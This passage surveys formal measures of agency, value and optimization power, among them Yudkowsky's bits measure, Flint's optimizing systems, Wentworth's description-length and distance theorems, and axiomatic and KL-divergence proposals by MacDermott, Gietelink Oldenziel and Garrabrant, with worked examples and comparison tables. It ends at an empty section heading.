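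Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that Fagan's W measures an agent's effects on the world and not the quality of its internal model. Djordjevic proposes counting only the information that helps the agent survive or reach its goal, then dividing it by the energy dissipated in acquiring it. In a calculated example, three imaginary machines each see two bits, only one of which matters. The first stores the bit that matters, the second stores both, and the third stores only the irrelevant one. In units of Landauer's minimum, they dissipate 16, 24 and 16, so their efficiencies are 1/16, 1/24 and 0. Djordjevic says it would count against the theory if, among systems on the same hardware and tasks, useful information did not predict performance in new conditions better than the number of parameters or the energy used.

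### A coding theorem for value

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, starts from an agent that divides a scarce resource, such as money or computing time, among several goals. If goal *i* has weight *k*ᵢ and receives an amount *e*ᵢ, the value is

V = Σ *k*ᵢ ln *e*ᵢ

The logarithm follows from the assumption that changing the unit of the resource only adds a constant to the value. Under Qian's capacity theorem, a signal about the world can raise the growth rate of an agent that reinvests its gains by at most the mutual information between the signal and the world.

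For example, a gambler bets on coin tosses at even odds and has a tip that is right 89 per cent of the time. The best strategy is to put 89 per cent of the money on the tip and 11 per cent on the other side every time. The money then grows by half a bit per toss, so it doubles every two tosses on average. A gambler who puts 99.9 per cent on the tip loses money in the long run. Qian acknowledges that the theorem generalizes a result John Kelly published in 1956.

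Because the theorem is proved, experiments can only test whether it applies to actual agents. Qian treated the answers of ten language models on three classification tasks as tips about the correct answers. Qian estimated how reliable each answer was from one part of the data, then calculated how fast a gambler using those estimates would have grown richer on the rest. Growth rose by 0.935 for each unit of mutual information, close to the predicted 1. However, the models themselves did not place any bets. Qian also notes that the two quantities are equal by arithmetic when both steps use the same data. The result therefore mainly shows that the models made similar errors in both parts. The pass mark set in advance was also low, since any slope reliably above zero would have passed.

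Other parts of the theory were riskier. Qian had claimed that the growth rates of separate agents could not add up to more than the entropy of the world they observe. A reviewer found this wrong, because two agents with perfect information can each grow at the full rate. In a later experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 competed for a shared pool, and the differences in their growth matched the differences in their information to within 0.046 nats. Another formula predicted how far a population's average goal would drift from its target. It requires agents with varied goals, but in all 72 runs the variety fell below the minimum set in advance, and Qian withdrew the formula as a claim about real populations.

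### Agency and velocity

All these quantities depend on something that a person has to choose first, such as a sensor, a reference machine, an energy boundary or a set of goal weights. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophers and argue that each depends on a choice:

1. An agent has a boundary. But a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
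2. It is the source of its actions. Whether a causal model contains such a source can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
3. It has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing just that.
4. It adapts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not if the rule itself has to change.

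The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a frame mathematically. *Agency in Physics* (2020) takes a different approach but similarly concludes that calling something an agent means leaving out the physical causes of its behaviour. A person pushing a piston can compress a gas, and so can wind driving air down a mountain.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. They propose a measurable necessary condition for agency, which is that a system's rules for processing information must change with its own past activity. Systems with no memory are in Class I, and those with memory but fixed rules are in Class II. Yet they put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang"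 thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The difference presumably depends on what one counts as the thermostat's memory, which is the kind of choice Abel and colleagues have in mind.

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists still consider it real. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train going at 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. A seated passenger is at rest relative to the train but moving relative to the ground, so it is no objection to frame-dependent agency if a thermostat is an agent in one frame and not in another. A frame-dependent answer is still not a matter of opinion, since the walker's speed relative to the train is a fact about the walker and the train.

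But physicists can convert a velocity measured on a train to one measured from the ground by adding the train's velocity. Some quantities are also the same in both frames, such as how fast the gap between two passengers closes (at everyday speeds). Agency has only partial equivalents. A coarser sensor can never raise empowerment, and a longer horizon can never lower it on a grid where the agent can always stay put. These are inequalities, so knowing the value with one sensor is not enough to calculate it with another.

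Qian compares the theory of value to relativity and suggests a price as the quantity that agents with different goals agree on. For each agent, the price is the sum of its goal weights divided by the amount of the resource it holds. But doubling all of an agent's weights doubles the price without changing the agent's choices, so the price depends on the arbitrary unit of utility.

Frame-dependence is therefore a bigger problem for agency than for velocity, at least for now. Entropy may be a fairer comparison, because it depends on which variables people choose and, like agency, has no simple conversion rule. But the second law holds for each suitable choice of variables, and agency has no comparable law. Abel and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggest that one might choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour. This would make the choice less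 arbitrary, but an engineer with a wiring diagram and a visitor who knows only the room temperature might still need different frames to predict the same thermostat's behaviour.

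## Optimization power in bits, 2008 to 2023

Empowerment measures the options open to an agent, and universal intelligence measures its average success across many environments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure that applies to a single outcome in *Optimization* (2008), using a Toyota Corolla as an example. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a vehicle. Some designs would be faster or safer, but a Corolla is still very unlikely to arise by chance.

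Optimization power says how tiny the target was. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes by the preferences of whatever is doing the optimizing.
2. Find the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one if no optimization took place. This requires a baseline distribution, which in the simplest version makes all outcomes equally likely.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

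OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

With eight equally likely outcomes, the chance of getting the second best or better is 2/8 = 1/4, so the second best is worth 2 bits. The best is worth 3 bits and the worst is worth zero. A one-in-a-million outcome is worth 19.9 bits. The formula uses only the ranking, so rescaling someone's utilities doesn't change the result.

If an action can have several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages their scores. An even chance of the best and the worst of the eight outcomes scores 1.5 bits, which is less than the score for getting the second best with certainty. But an outcome chosen at random still scores about 1.09 bits on average, and a winning bet on a single number at a 37-pocket roulette wheel scores 5.2 bits through luck alone.

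Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) relates the measure to entropy. Suppose a switch will either save or destroy the world, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, and by the second law at least as much entropy must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Total entropy does not fall, but nobody cares about the photon. If people cared equally about every detail of the world, they could not improve one part at the expense of another.

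### Evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky wanted to use the measure as evidence of an optimizer, since the more bits an outcome scores, the more surprising it would be without one. But this works only if one knows the optimizer's preferences, because any outcome ranks first under some set of preferences. If 30 coin flips produce an irregular pattern, one could claim that the coin preferred exactly that pattern and credit it with 30 bits.

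As a safeguard, he requires that describing a system's goal and power shorten the description of its behavior by more than it adds. Naming the coin's pattern as its goal takes about 30 bits and explains 30 bits of data, so nothing is gained. If the coin then repeated the whole pattern, the same description would save another 30 bits. Even then, we should attribute a goal to the coin only if there is no simpler explanation. If a coin always lands heads, we can describe that without giving it a goal. Goals are more useful for explaining Deep Blue, because a spectator can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

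One reader objected that the formula repeats a mistake people make with p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Suppose any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The right comparison is between the probability of the actual outcome with an optimizer and its probability without one. The objection is correct, and optimization power supplies at most one of these two probabilities. It gives the right answer if an optimizer is equally likely to be of any strength.

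Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems. He called the measure a "gold standard" that people can only approximate, just as they can only approximate ideal reasoning with probabilities. Engineers could calculate how far they were from Shannon's limit, but nobody can count the arrangements of 10²⁹ atoms that would make a better car than a Corolla.

### Effort and resources

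The formula does not depend on how the optimizer found the outcome. Another reader pointed out in 2008 that the best algorithm by this measure is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence means efficient optimization, so one should divide optimization power by the resources used. He considers evolution stupid by human standards because, although it can make a butterfly and no engineer can, it needs millions of species and an enormous amount of time to do so.

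Dividing bits by resources makes a program's measured "intelligence" depend mainly on how ambitious a target someone gives it. A blind search needs about a thousand tries to find a one-in-a-thousand outcome, worth 10 bits, and about a million tries to find a one-in-a-million outcome, worth 20. The same program gets 1/500 as many bits per try on the second task. Yudkowsky also suggested asking how much thought it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. This avoids the division but requires a way to measure thought.

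The debate resumed under Armstrong (2012), *How to measure optimisation power*. A defender of the measure argued that it already includes time, because a program that will be destroyed in a year gets no credit for a search that takes longer. A critic replied that a ten-minute search and a ten-year search would then get different scores. The defender accepted this and said that the score belongs to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply. This is reasonable, since channel capacity also belongs to a particular line, but it means that an algorithm has no optimization power of its own.

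Easy and hard problems can also score the same. Finding the one 1,000-digit binary number that solves a subtraction scores 1,000 bits, and so does finding the only assignment of true and false to 1,000 variables that makes a logical formula true. A computer does the subtraction instantly but may need vastly longer for the formula. When a reader made a similar point in 2008, Yudkowsky, who meant to measure only the size of the target, replied that effort depends on the searcher and that a far more capable mind might find chess trivial.

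Armstrong himself worried that the number of bits does not indicate how good the solution is. An AI might find a plan that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and nobody would need to fear that AI. Commenters replied that some problems leave little room for improvement. If half of all plans succeed at least 99 per cent of the time, one bit is enough to find one of them, and a hundred more bits can raise the success rate by at most one percentage point. That is true, but the bits alone do not measure how much an AI can change, which is what someone worried about it wants to know.

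*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities by measuring them from the worst possible outcome. Shifting or rescaling the utilities then has no effect. But adding an outcome that is far worse than the rest and never happens changes the score.

### Choosing the baseline

When people count outcomes, the score depends on which outcomes they list. If they add eight terrible outcomes to a list of eight, the score of the second best rises from 2 bits to 3. A baseline with realistic probabilities avoids this, because outcomes that would never happen add almost nothing to the score, but someone then has to decide what would happen without optimization.

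A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons, one that produces your ideal world and one that produces a taco. The number of bits each press scores depends on the baseline, and neither of two possible baselines is obviously wrong. If the baseline treats all possible worlds alike, pressing the first button scores vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press. If the baseline is someone pressing one of the two buttons at random, the ideal world scores 1 bit and the taco zero, and credit for the rest goes to whoever built the button.

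The same commenter notes that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that the baseline should reflect this. But estimating how likely each outcome is in each place amounts to estimating how hard it is to achieve, which is most of what the measure was supposed to determine.

The baseline also depends on who chooses it. Yudkowsky observed that when people find a solution obvious, it seems to them to need no optimization, though a chimpanzee might never find it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress, since machines had not yet matched the solutions that people take for granted.

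Another commenter found it odd that knowing more about a system could make it less of an optimizer, as when a programmer knows exactly what an algorithm will output and so is not surprised by the result. The defender replied that the baseline describes what one would expect without the optimizer, so knowledge of the optimizer does not count. The commenter answered that nobody would accept a definition of "atom" that depended on someone's expectations. The defender then distinguished measuring from defining, noting that length measures an object without defining what an object is.

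Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, raised a harder problem. Yudkowsky had once described a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He could predict that they would arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. The natural baseline for measuring the friend's optimization power is a driver who turns at random. But Yudkowsky's beliefs do not provide this baseline, because he expects the friend to reach the airport by whatever route. To construct it, he has to ignore what he knows about the friend's skill but keep what he knows about the streets and the car. He can do this only if he already knows which part of the scene is the agent, so researchers can use optimization power to test a suspected agent but not to find one.

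Demski's 2023 alternative uses Alice's actual beliefs, so it needs no such forgetting. Alice regards Bob as an agent with a certain goal if, on learning what he chose, she would make the same choice to pursue that goal. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice has not, she would copy his bet. This test gives only a yes or no answer. To compare agents, Demski suggests ranking one above another if Alice would still follow the first agent's choice after learning the second's, but he had not proved that such rankings are consistent.

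### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization without a separate agent. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition covers the whole system, so a building site includes the builders as well as the bricks, and if someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again.

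Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates √2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends at √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. With the step size in the published code, any positive first guess below about 15.8 leads to √2, but a guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess of 100 moves further away at every step. Flint's claim that the first guess can be any number is therefore false for that step size. Flint does hold that every basin has an edge, and one can calculate it here because only one variable matters.

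Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it does not return to its old orbit after a nudge. The definition also handles two difficult cases from Daniel Filan. The first is a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules in a small region, so a definition based only on improbable states might count it as an optimizer. Under this definition it is not one, because the water starts in that region and a molecule placed outside does not go back in. The second is a liver, since its owner could not earn money without it. Flint thinks asking whether the liver is optimizing for money is a mistake, like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

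Flint suggests three things to measure:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can survive, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. The two are easy to separate in a robot moving a vase, but not in a growing tree.
- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's vase somewhere else, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

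None of these has a formula yet, and robustness may not reduce to one number. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley unless something blocks it. With a robot to lift the ball over barriers, the system survives many more disturbances. But the robot also adds a new danger, because flipping one bit in its memory could make it carry the ball uphill.

One reader asked how much smaller the target has to be, and whether a system is still optimizing if its target leaves out only one possible state. The ratio of the two sizes could be expressed in bits, but this requires a way to compare sets of states, which brings back part of the baseline problem. Flint also has to choose a time limit, because every closed system eventually runs down. The definition is still useful for deciding cases, but Flint proved no theorem about it and reported no measured values.

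### Wentworth's description lengths

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, started from Shannon's theory. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), to optimize the world is to make it shorter to describe in a particular code. The code gives short descriptions to desirable states and long ones to undesirable states. Any utility function *u* over a finite set of states can be turned into such a code by assigning each state the probability

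P(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z

where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best code for these probabilities uses −log₂ P(x) bits for state *x*, which is

log₂ Z − α·u(x)

The first term is the same for every state. Whatever raises expected utility therefore shortens the expected description, and the reverse.

Take a building site with four possible states, and let α be 1.

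| State | Utility | Probability in the code | Length (bits) | Length if utilities double (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 |
| House without a roof | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2.46 |
| Pile of lumber | 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 4.46 |
| Heap of bricks | 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 4.46 |

Turning the lumber into a finished house saves 2 bits. Doubling the utilities does not change the owner's preferences, but the same work then saves 4 bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects, the number of bits saved is just the gain in utility renamed, so it has no more natural a unit than utility does. Wentworth had already pointed out that α can be chosen freely. The theorem is valid, but it does not provide a measure of optimization power.

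The expected description length is the entropy of the actual state plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual probabilities and the code's. The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed when the code was designed for other probabilities. Suppose builders have an even chance of finishing a house or leaving off the roof, and the average description is 1.5 bits long. Then 1 bit is entropy and 0.5 is divergence. An optimizer can shorten the average description by making the world more predictable or by making it more like the code's model.

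Wentworth described optimization as pushing the world into a small set of states, but a commenter on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* showed that the set need not be small. If the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally, then getting everything it wants narrows the world only from 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth hoped eventually to prove that any system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states must contain a model of the world and a search process. Another commenter offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof, noting that Wentworth did not yet have one.

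### Optimization over a distance

In 2022 Wentworth proved a theorem about how optimization weakens as its effects spread. He measured optimization in bits, as the divergence between what actually happens and a reference distribution. If a marble could be in any of 16 slots and someone shakes the box so that it ends up in one of a particular 4, that is 2 bits of optimization. The measure does not depend on preferences, so shaking the marble into one of the 4 worst slots also counts as 2 bits.

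Let A be what the optimizer does, M some later effect, and D the divergence. The world responds to any given action in the same way in both distributions, so once A is known, M adds no further divergence. We can split up the divergence for A and M together in two ways:

D(A, M) = D(A)

D(A, M) = D(M) + D(A given M)

A divergence is never negative, so D(M) cannot be larger than D(A). For example, if someone turns on a switch that would otherwise be equally likely to be on or off, that is 1 bit. If the switch controls a lamp through a faulty connection that reverses the signal 11 per cent of the time, 0.50 bits reach the lamp. After a second such connection, only 0.29 bits remain.

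A reader recognized the result as a textbook theorem related to the second law of thermodynamics, and Wentworth thanked them for the connection. Another reader applied it to an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second. In an hour a player can supply 36 million bits, so anything the player can make certain must have had a chance of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 with random inputs. But if the player walks away, the inputs are all zero. With that as the reference distribution, pressing a single key gives an infinite divergence, and the theorem sets no limit. The theorem holds for any reference distribution but provides no way to choose one.

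A few bits can also have a very large effect. One commenter imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. Wentworth agreed that this would take few bits, but replied that the sender could not choose the superintelligence's goal with so few. Bits in this sense measure how precisely someone selects an outcome, not how much the world changes.

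### The measuring stick of utility

Wentworth's next problem was how to show that a system has a utility function in a nontrivial sense. Suppose a customer pays a dollar to change a pepperoni pizza to mushroom, another to change mushroom to anchovy, and a third to change anchovy back to pepperoni. The customer has spent three dollars to end up with the original pizza. No utility function over toppings seems to explain this behaviour.

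The argument depends on the money, because without it we could say that the customer simply enjoys changing pizzas. Money rules this out because payments add up and, other things being equal, the customer prefers more money to less. Wentworth called a resource with these two properties a measuring stick of utility. He asked how one could recognize such a resource in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, where nobody knows in advance what serves as money or energy.

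This is a version of the coordination problem that early thermometer makers faced. We can use a resource to learn what an agent wants only if we already know that the agent wants the resource, which requires some idea of its goals. Wentworth argued that energy and money help with so many goals that most effective agents will want them. But readers pointed out that people value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so equal payments need not represent equal amounts of utility. Money could still rank what a person wants, which is enough for the pizza argument, but Wentworth left the general problem open.

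### What one bit of observation can do

In 2023 Wentworth conjectured that observing one extra bit lets a system perform at most one extra bit of optimization. To make this precise, he gave the system a random goal and measured optimization as the most an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. This maximum is a channel capacity, with the goal as the message. In the simplest case, the outcome is 1 if the system's binary action differs from a hidden random digit, and 0 if they match. A system that cannot see the digit has no control over the outcome, so it has zero bits of optimization. If it can see the digit, it can produce either outcome, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimization, which is consistent with the conjecture.

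Readers soon helped to refute it. Suppose a system sends a 1,000-digit binary number, and the outcome is that number if its last digit matches a hidden random digit, and zero otherwise. A system that sees the hidden digit can always match it and control the other 999 digits, while a system that cannot see it fails half the time, so its capacity is only about 500 bits. One bit of observation therefore adds about 499 bits of optimization, and longer numbers would make the gain arbitrarily large.

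Passwords have an even larger effect. If a 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million bits, someone who knows the password can send all million, while someone who has to guess it gets an average of about a billionth of a bit through. Wentworth came to suspect that knowing one bit can at most roughly double the capacity, since a system without access to the bit can always guess it and be right half the time.

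One reader objected that the world is not usually locked in this way, and that someone must have built the lock. Another replied that a little knowledge of chemistry, such as which catalyst to use for making ammonia, has also had enormous effects. Here the measure was precise enough to show that a plausible conjecture was false, which is some of what a central quantity should do. But Wentworth's theorems take probabilities as given, and neither he nor Yudkowsky nor Flint used these ideas to measure a real system. According to *Defining optimization*, a page from Altair's group Dovetail, the group is still looking for a formal definition and for practical ways to calculate an optimizer's strength.

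## The 2023 attempt to derive a measure of optimization from axioms

Yudkowsky and Wentworth each started with a formula, and readers then looked for its defects. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the alignment researchers who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, tried the opposite approach in its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023). They listed what a good measure should do and asked which formulas would do it. Shannon had derived entropy this way, and his three conditions determined the formula except for the choice of unit. If a similar list worked for optimization, nobody would have to defend a particular formula.

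The measure compares two sets of probabilities. The baseline *p* gives the chance of each outcome without optimization, and *q* gives the chances under the action the agent takes. A utility function *u* represents the agent's preferences. E_p[u] and E_q[u] are the expected values of *u* under *p* and *q*, and OP(p, q, u) is the amount of optimization.

### Six conditions and a seventh

1. Continuity: a very small change in *p*, *q* or *u* changes OP only slightly.
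2. Scale invariance: OP(p, q, a·u) = OP(p, q, u) for any positive *a*.
3. Shift invariance: OP(p, q, u + b) = OP(p, q, u) for any *b*.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q[u] = E_p[u].
5. Strict monotonicity: if another action has probabilities *r*, and E_q[u] > E_r[u], then OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u).
6. Convex-linearity: OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λ·OP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)·OP(p, r, u) for any λ from 0 to 1.

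The two invariance conditions are there because utility has no natural unit or zero. Conditions 4 and 5 together make OP positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Convex-linearity means that an agent who tosses a coin to choose between two actions gets the average of the two actions' scores. It also means that each outcome has its own score and OP is the average of these scores, just as entropy is the average of −log *p*.

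The seventh condition is informal and requires the measure to be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about expected utility directly. A weird one might change when someone adds an impossible outcome to the list.

### Proposition 1

According to Proposition 1, the six formal conditions hold exactly when OP is the expected value, under *q*, of a shifted and rescaled version of *u*. The argument takes five steps:

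1. Any *q* is a mixture of certain outcomes. By convex-linearity, OP is therefore E_q[v], where v(x) is the score for getting outcome *x* with certainty.
2. By strict monotonicity, ranking actions by the expected value of *v* gives the same order as ranking them by the expected value of *u*.
3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in zero and unit. So v = a·u + b, with *a* positive.
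4. The baseline must score zero, so E_p[v] = 0, which fixes *b*.
5. Writing *s* for 1/*a*, this leaves

OP = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / s

The unit *s* can depend on the baseline and the utilities but not on what the agent achieves. It has to double when the utilities double and stay the same when a constant is added to all of them. Any continuous *s* with these properties meets all six conditions.

For a given agent and baseline, the measure is the gain in expected utility divided by another quantity. This is disappointing compared with Shannon's result. He showed that his measure had to contain a logarithm, even though his conditions didn't involve logarithms, whereas expected utility was already part of the conditions used here.

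MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven conditions. The result is not a proof, because the seventh condition has no exact definition and *s* is still free. The choice of *s* determines how agents with different goals compare. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst utilities meets the other six conditions, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens widens the gap and drives every score towards zero. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. This ignores impossible outcomes, but it gives any improvement an infinite score if the baseline result was certain. Some subtler choice might avoid both problems and be useful.

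Taken literally, the conditions are inconsistent for a more trivial reason. If we keep halving an agent's utilities, scale invariance keeps its score the same. But in the limit all outcomes have equal utility, and condition 4 makes the score zero, so the score has to jump. Excluding agents that are indifferent to everything fixes this and loses very little.

### Garrabrant's least change

Convex-linearity is the condition that makes the score an expected value, so it is the natural one to drop. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure without it. His proposal starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's preferences. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would give a result at least as good as the one achieved.

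For the disturbance, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the previous section described as a number of extra bits:

D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/r(x))

It is zero when *p* and *r* are the same and positive otherwise. When expected utility rises, Garrabrant's measure is

OP = min D(p‖r), over all *r* with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u]

Suppose half of all seedlings survive untended, and a gardener raises this to 90 per cent. Yudkowsky's measure scores an outcome by how improbable it is to do at least that well under the baseline, so a surviving seedling scores 1 bit and a dead one scores 0. The gardener's seedlings therefore average 0.9 bits, but untended seedlings average 0.5 bits even though nobody has optimized anything.

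With only two outcomes, the least change that reaches 90 per cent survival is the gardener's own, so Garrabrant's measure gives

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits

Untended seedlings score zero. If the gardener also paints 90 per cent of the pots red, when half would have been red anyway, the total disturbance doubles to 1.47 bits. The score stays at 0.74, because the gardener could get the same survival rate without painting the pots.

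If a coin toss decides whether the gardener comes, survival is 70 per cent, which scores 0.13 bits. Convex-linearity would require 0.37 bits, the average of 0.74 and zero. Single outcomes no longer have their own scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information.

They treat losses differently from gains. If expected utility falls, the score is minus the smallest change to *q* that would bring it back to the baseline level. A clumsy gardener who cuts survival to 10 per cent scores −0.53. This suits accidental damage. For deliberate harm, they suggest using minus the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as badly, which gives the same gardener −0.74.

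### The order of the divergence

Garrabrant's measure grows without limit as success approaches certainty. At 99 per cent survival it gives 2.33 bits, at 99.9 per cent 3.98, and at 100 per cent it is infinite. It also depends very little on how hard the target was to hit. A gardener who gets 90 per cent of orchid seeds to germinate scores 3.32 bits if one in a million would have germinated untended, and 3.31 if one in a thousand would have. Yudkowsky's measure gives 17.9 and 9.0 bits for the same two cases.

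D(p‖r) measures how much evidence an untended seed gives, on average, that nobody is tending the seeds. An untended orchid seed almost always fails, and failure is about ten times as likely without a gardener as with one. Each failure therefore gives about log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of evidence, however rare germination is without a gardener.

Swapping the order to minimize D(r‖p) measures how much evidence tended seeds provide that someone is tending them, which is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. The orchid gardener then scores 17.5 bits. For gains, the swapped version still meets conditions 2 to 5 if the baseline gives every outcome some chance, and it agrees with Yudkowsky's measure when the best outcome is certain to occur. But it is not continuous, because the score in that case drops suddenly when a second outcome becomes just as good. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel noted that other measures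 of disturbance were possible but worked out only one.

| Seedling survival | Yudkowsky (bits) | Garrabrant (bits) | Garrabrant, order swapped (bits) | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Each order has an operational meaning in another field. Garrabrant's formula also appears in the theory of bandits, which studies how to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a short proof of a classic result. Suppose one machine pays out half the time and another 90 per cent of the time. Any strategy that does well on all such problems must, in the long run, try the worse machine at least about ln T / 0.51 times in T plays, where 0.51 is our 0.74 bits expressed in nats. For a million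 plays that is about 27 times, though the bound is accurate only in very long runs. The swapped version measures how unlikely a lucky result is. The chance that at least 90 of 100 untended seedlings survive is about 1 in 2⁵⁶, or 0.56 bits per seedling, and this figure approaches 0.53 as the number of seedlings grows.

These theorems concern learning and chance, and neither establishes a limit on what an optimizer can do. But they are closer to a coding theorem than anything that follows from the six conditions alone.

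### How the earlier proposals score

| Measure | Continuity | Scale | Shift | Zero | Monotonicity | Convex-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yudkowsky, weighted by utility | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Altair's rate | except at zero | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Garrabrant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Yudkowsky's measure fails monotonicity when, for example, three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The measure also fails continuity, because as the middle outcome's utility rises, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits until the middle utility reaches 4, then jumps down to 0.58.

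The utility-weighted version uses the share of the baseline's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the seedling example, it gives zero bits for every result, even certain survival. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the gardener's score to 0.90, and as that outcome gets worse, the measure approaches Yudkowsky's. The formula is therefore brittle, but not in the way MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe. They say that a sufficiently bad outcome with zero probability can push the score as low as one likes.

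Altair's proposal is older. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, wanted a rate that has the same sign as the change in expected utility (EU). Altair also wanted constant optimization power to mean exponential growth in expected utility, since optimizers tend to use their gains to make further gains. The rate of change, EU′, fails the second test. Dividing it by EU gives exponential growth, but the sign is wrong when expected utility is negative. Altair tentatively settled on

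OP = EU′ / |EU|

and was unhappy with it, because fundamental equations rarely contain absolute values and this one is infinite at zero. It also depends on where zero is. Growth from 100 to 110 in a year is 10 per cent, but if we add 900 to every utility, the same improvement is 1 per cent.

In defence, Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, at the point where an optimizer has no resources and so cannot do anything. That zero is reasonable for measuring resources, but an agent can have preferences about worlds in which it has none. One reader preferred plain EU′, arguing that utility grows exponentially only when optimization power is itself growing. Another suggested dividing by a standard deviation, eleven years before the similar comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. A later forum thread, *What is optimization power, formally?*, called the attempt promising but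 inconclusive.

### Difficulty, desirability and orderings

A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned the conditions. Suppose someone who wants to maximize income can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Strict monotonicity then requires the job to score higher, although the robbery may be much harder to carry out. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that optimization power could reasonably mean difficulty. The case for their condition is that one might want to credit only useful optimization, and not a difficult feat that brings the agent little it wants. Neither the conditions nor Proposition 1 can settle which of these two concepts to use.

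Altair, who by 2023 had given up on utilities, objected that optimization only moves a state up an ordering. Natural selection doesn't choose between gambles, as an agent with utilities does. It produces mutations, and some of the organisms die. If Altair is right, Yudkowsky's measure does not need to satisfy conditions about expected utility, and its failures in the table matter much less.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from Altair's group Dovetail, defends orderings for their generality, since theorems that assume less apply to more systems. But *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that ranks cannot be summed over the steps of a process. One can only pick a particular rank, such as the lowest or the median, and the choice is arbitrary. The piece suggests converting ranks into bits instead, which again requires a baseline distribution.

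### Adding up

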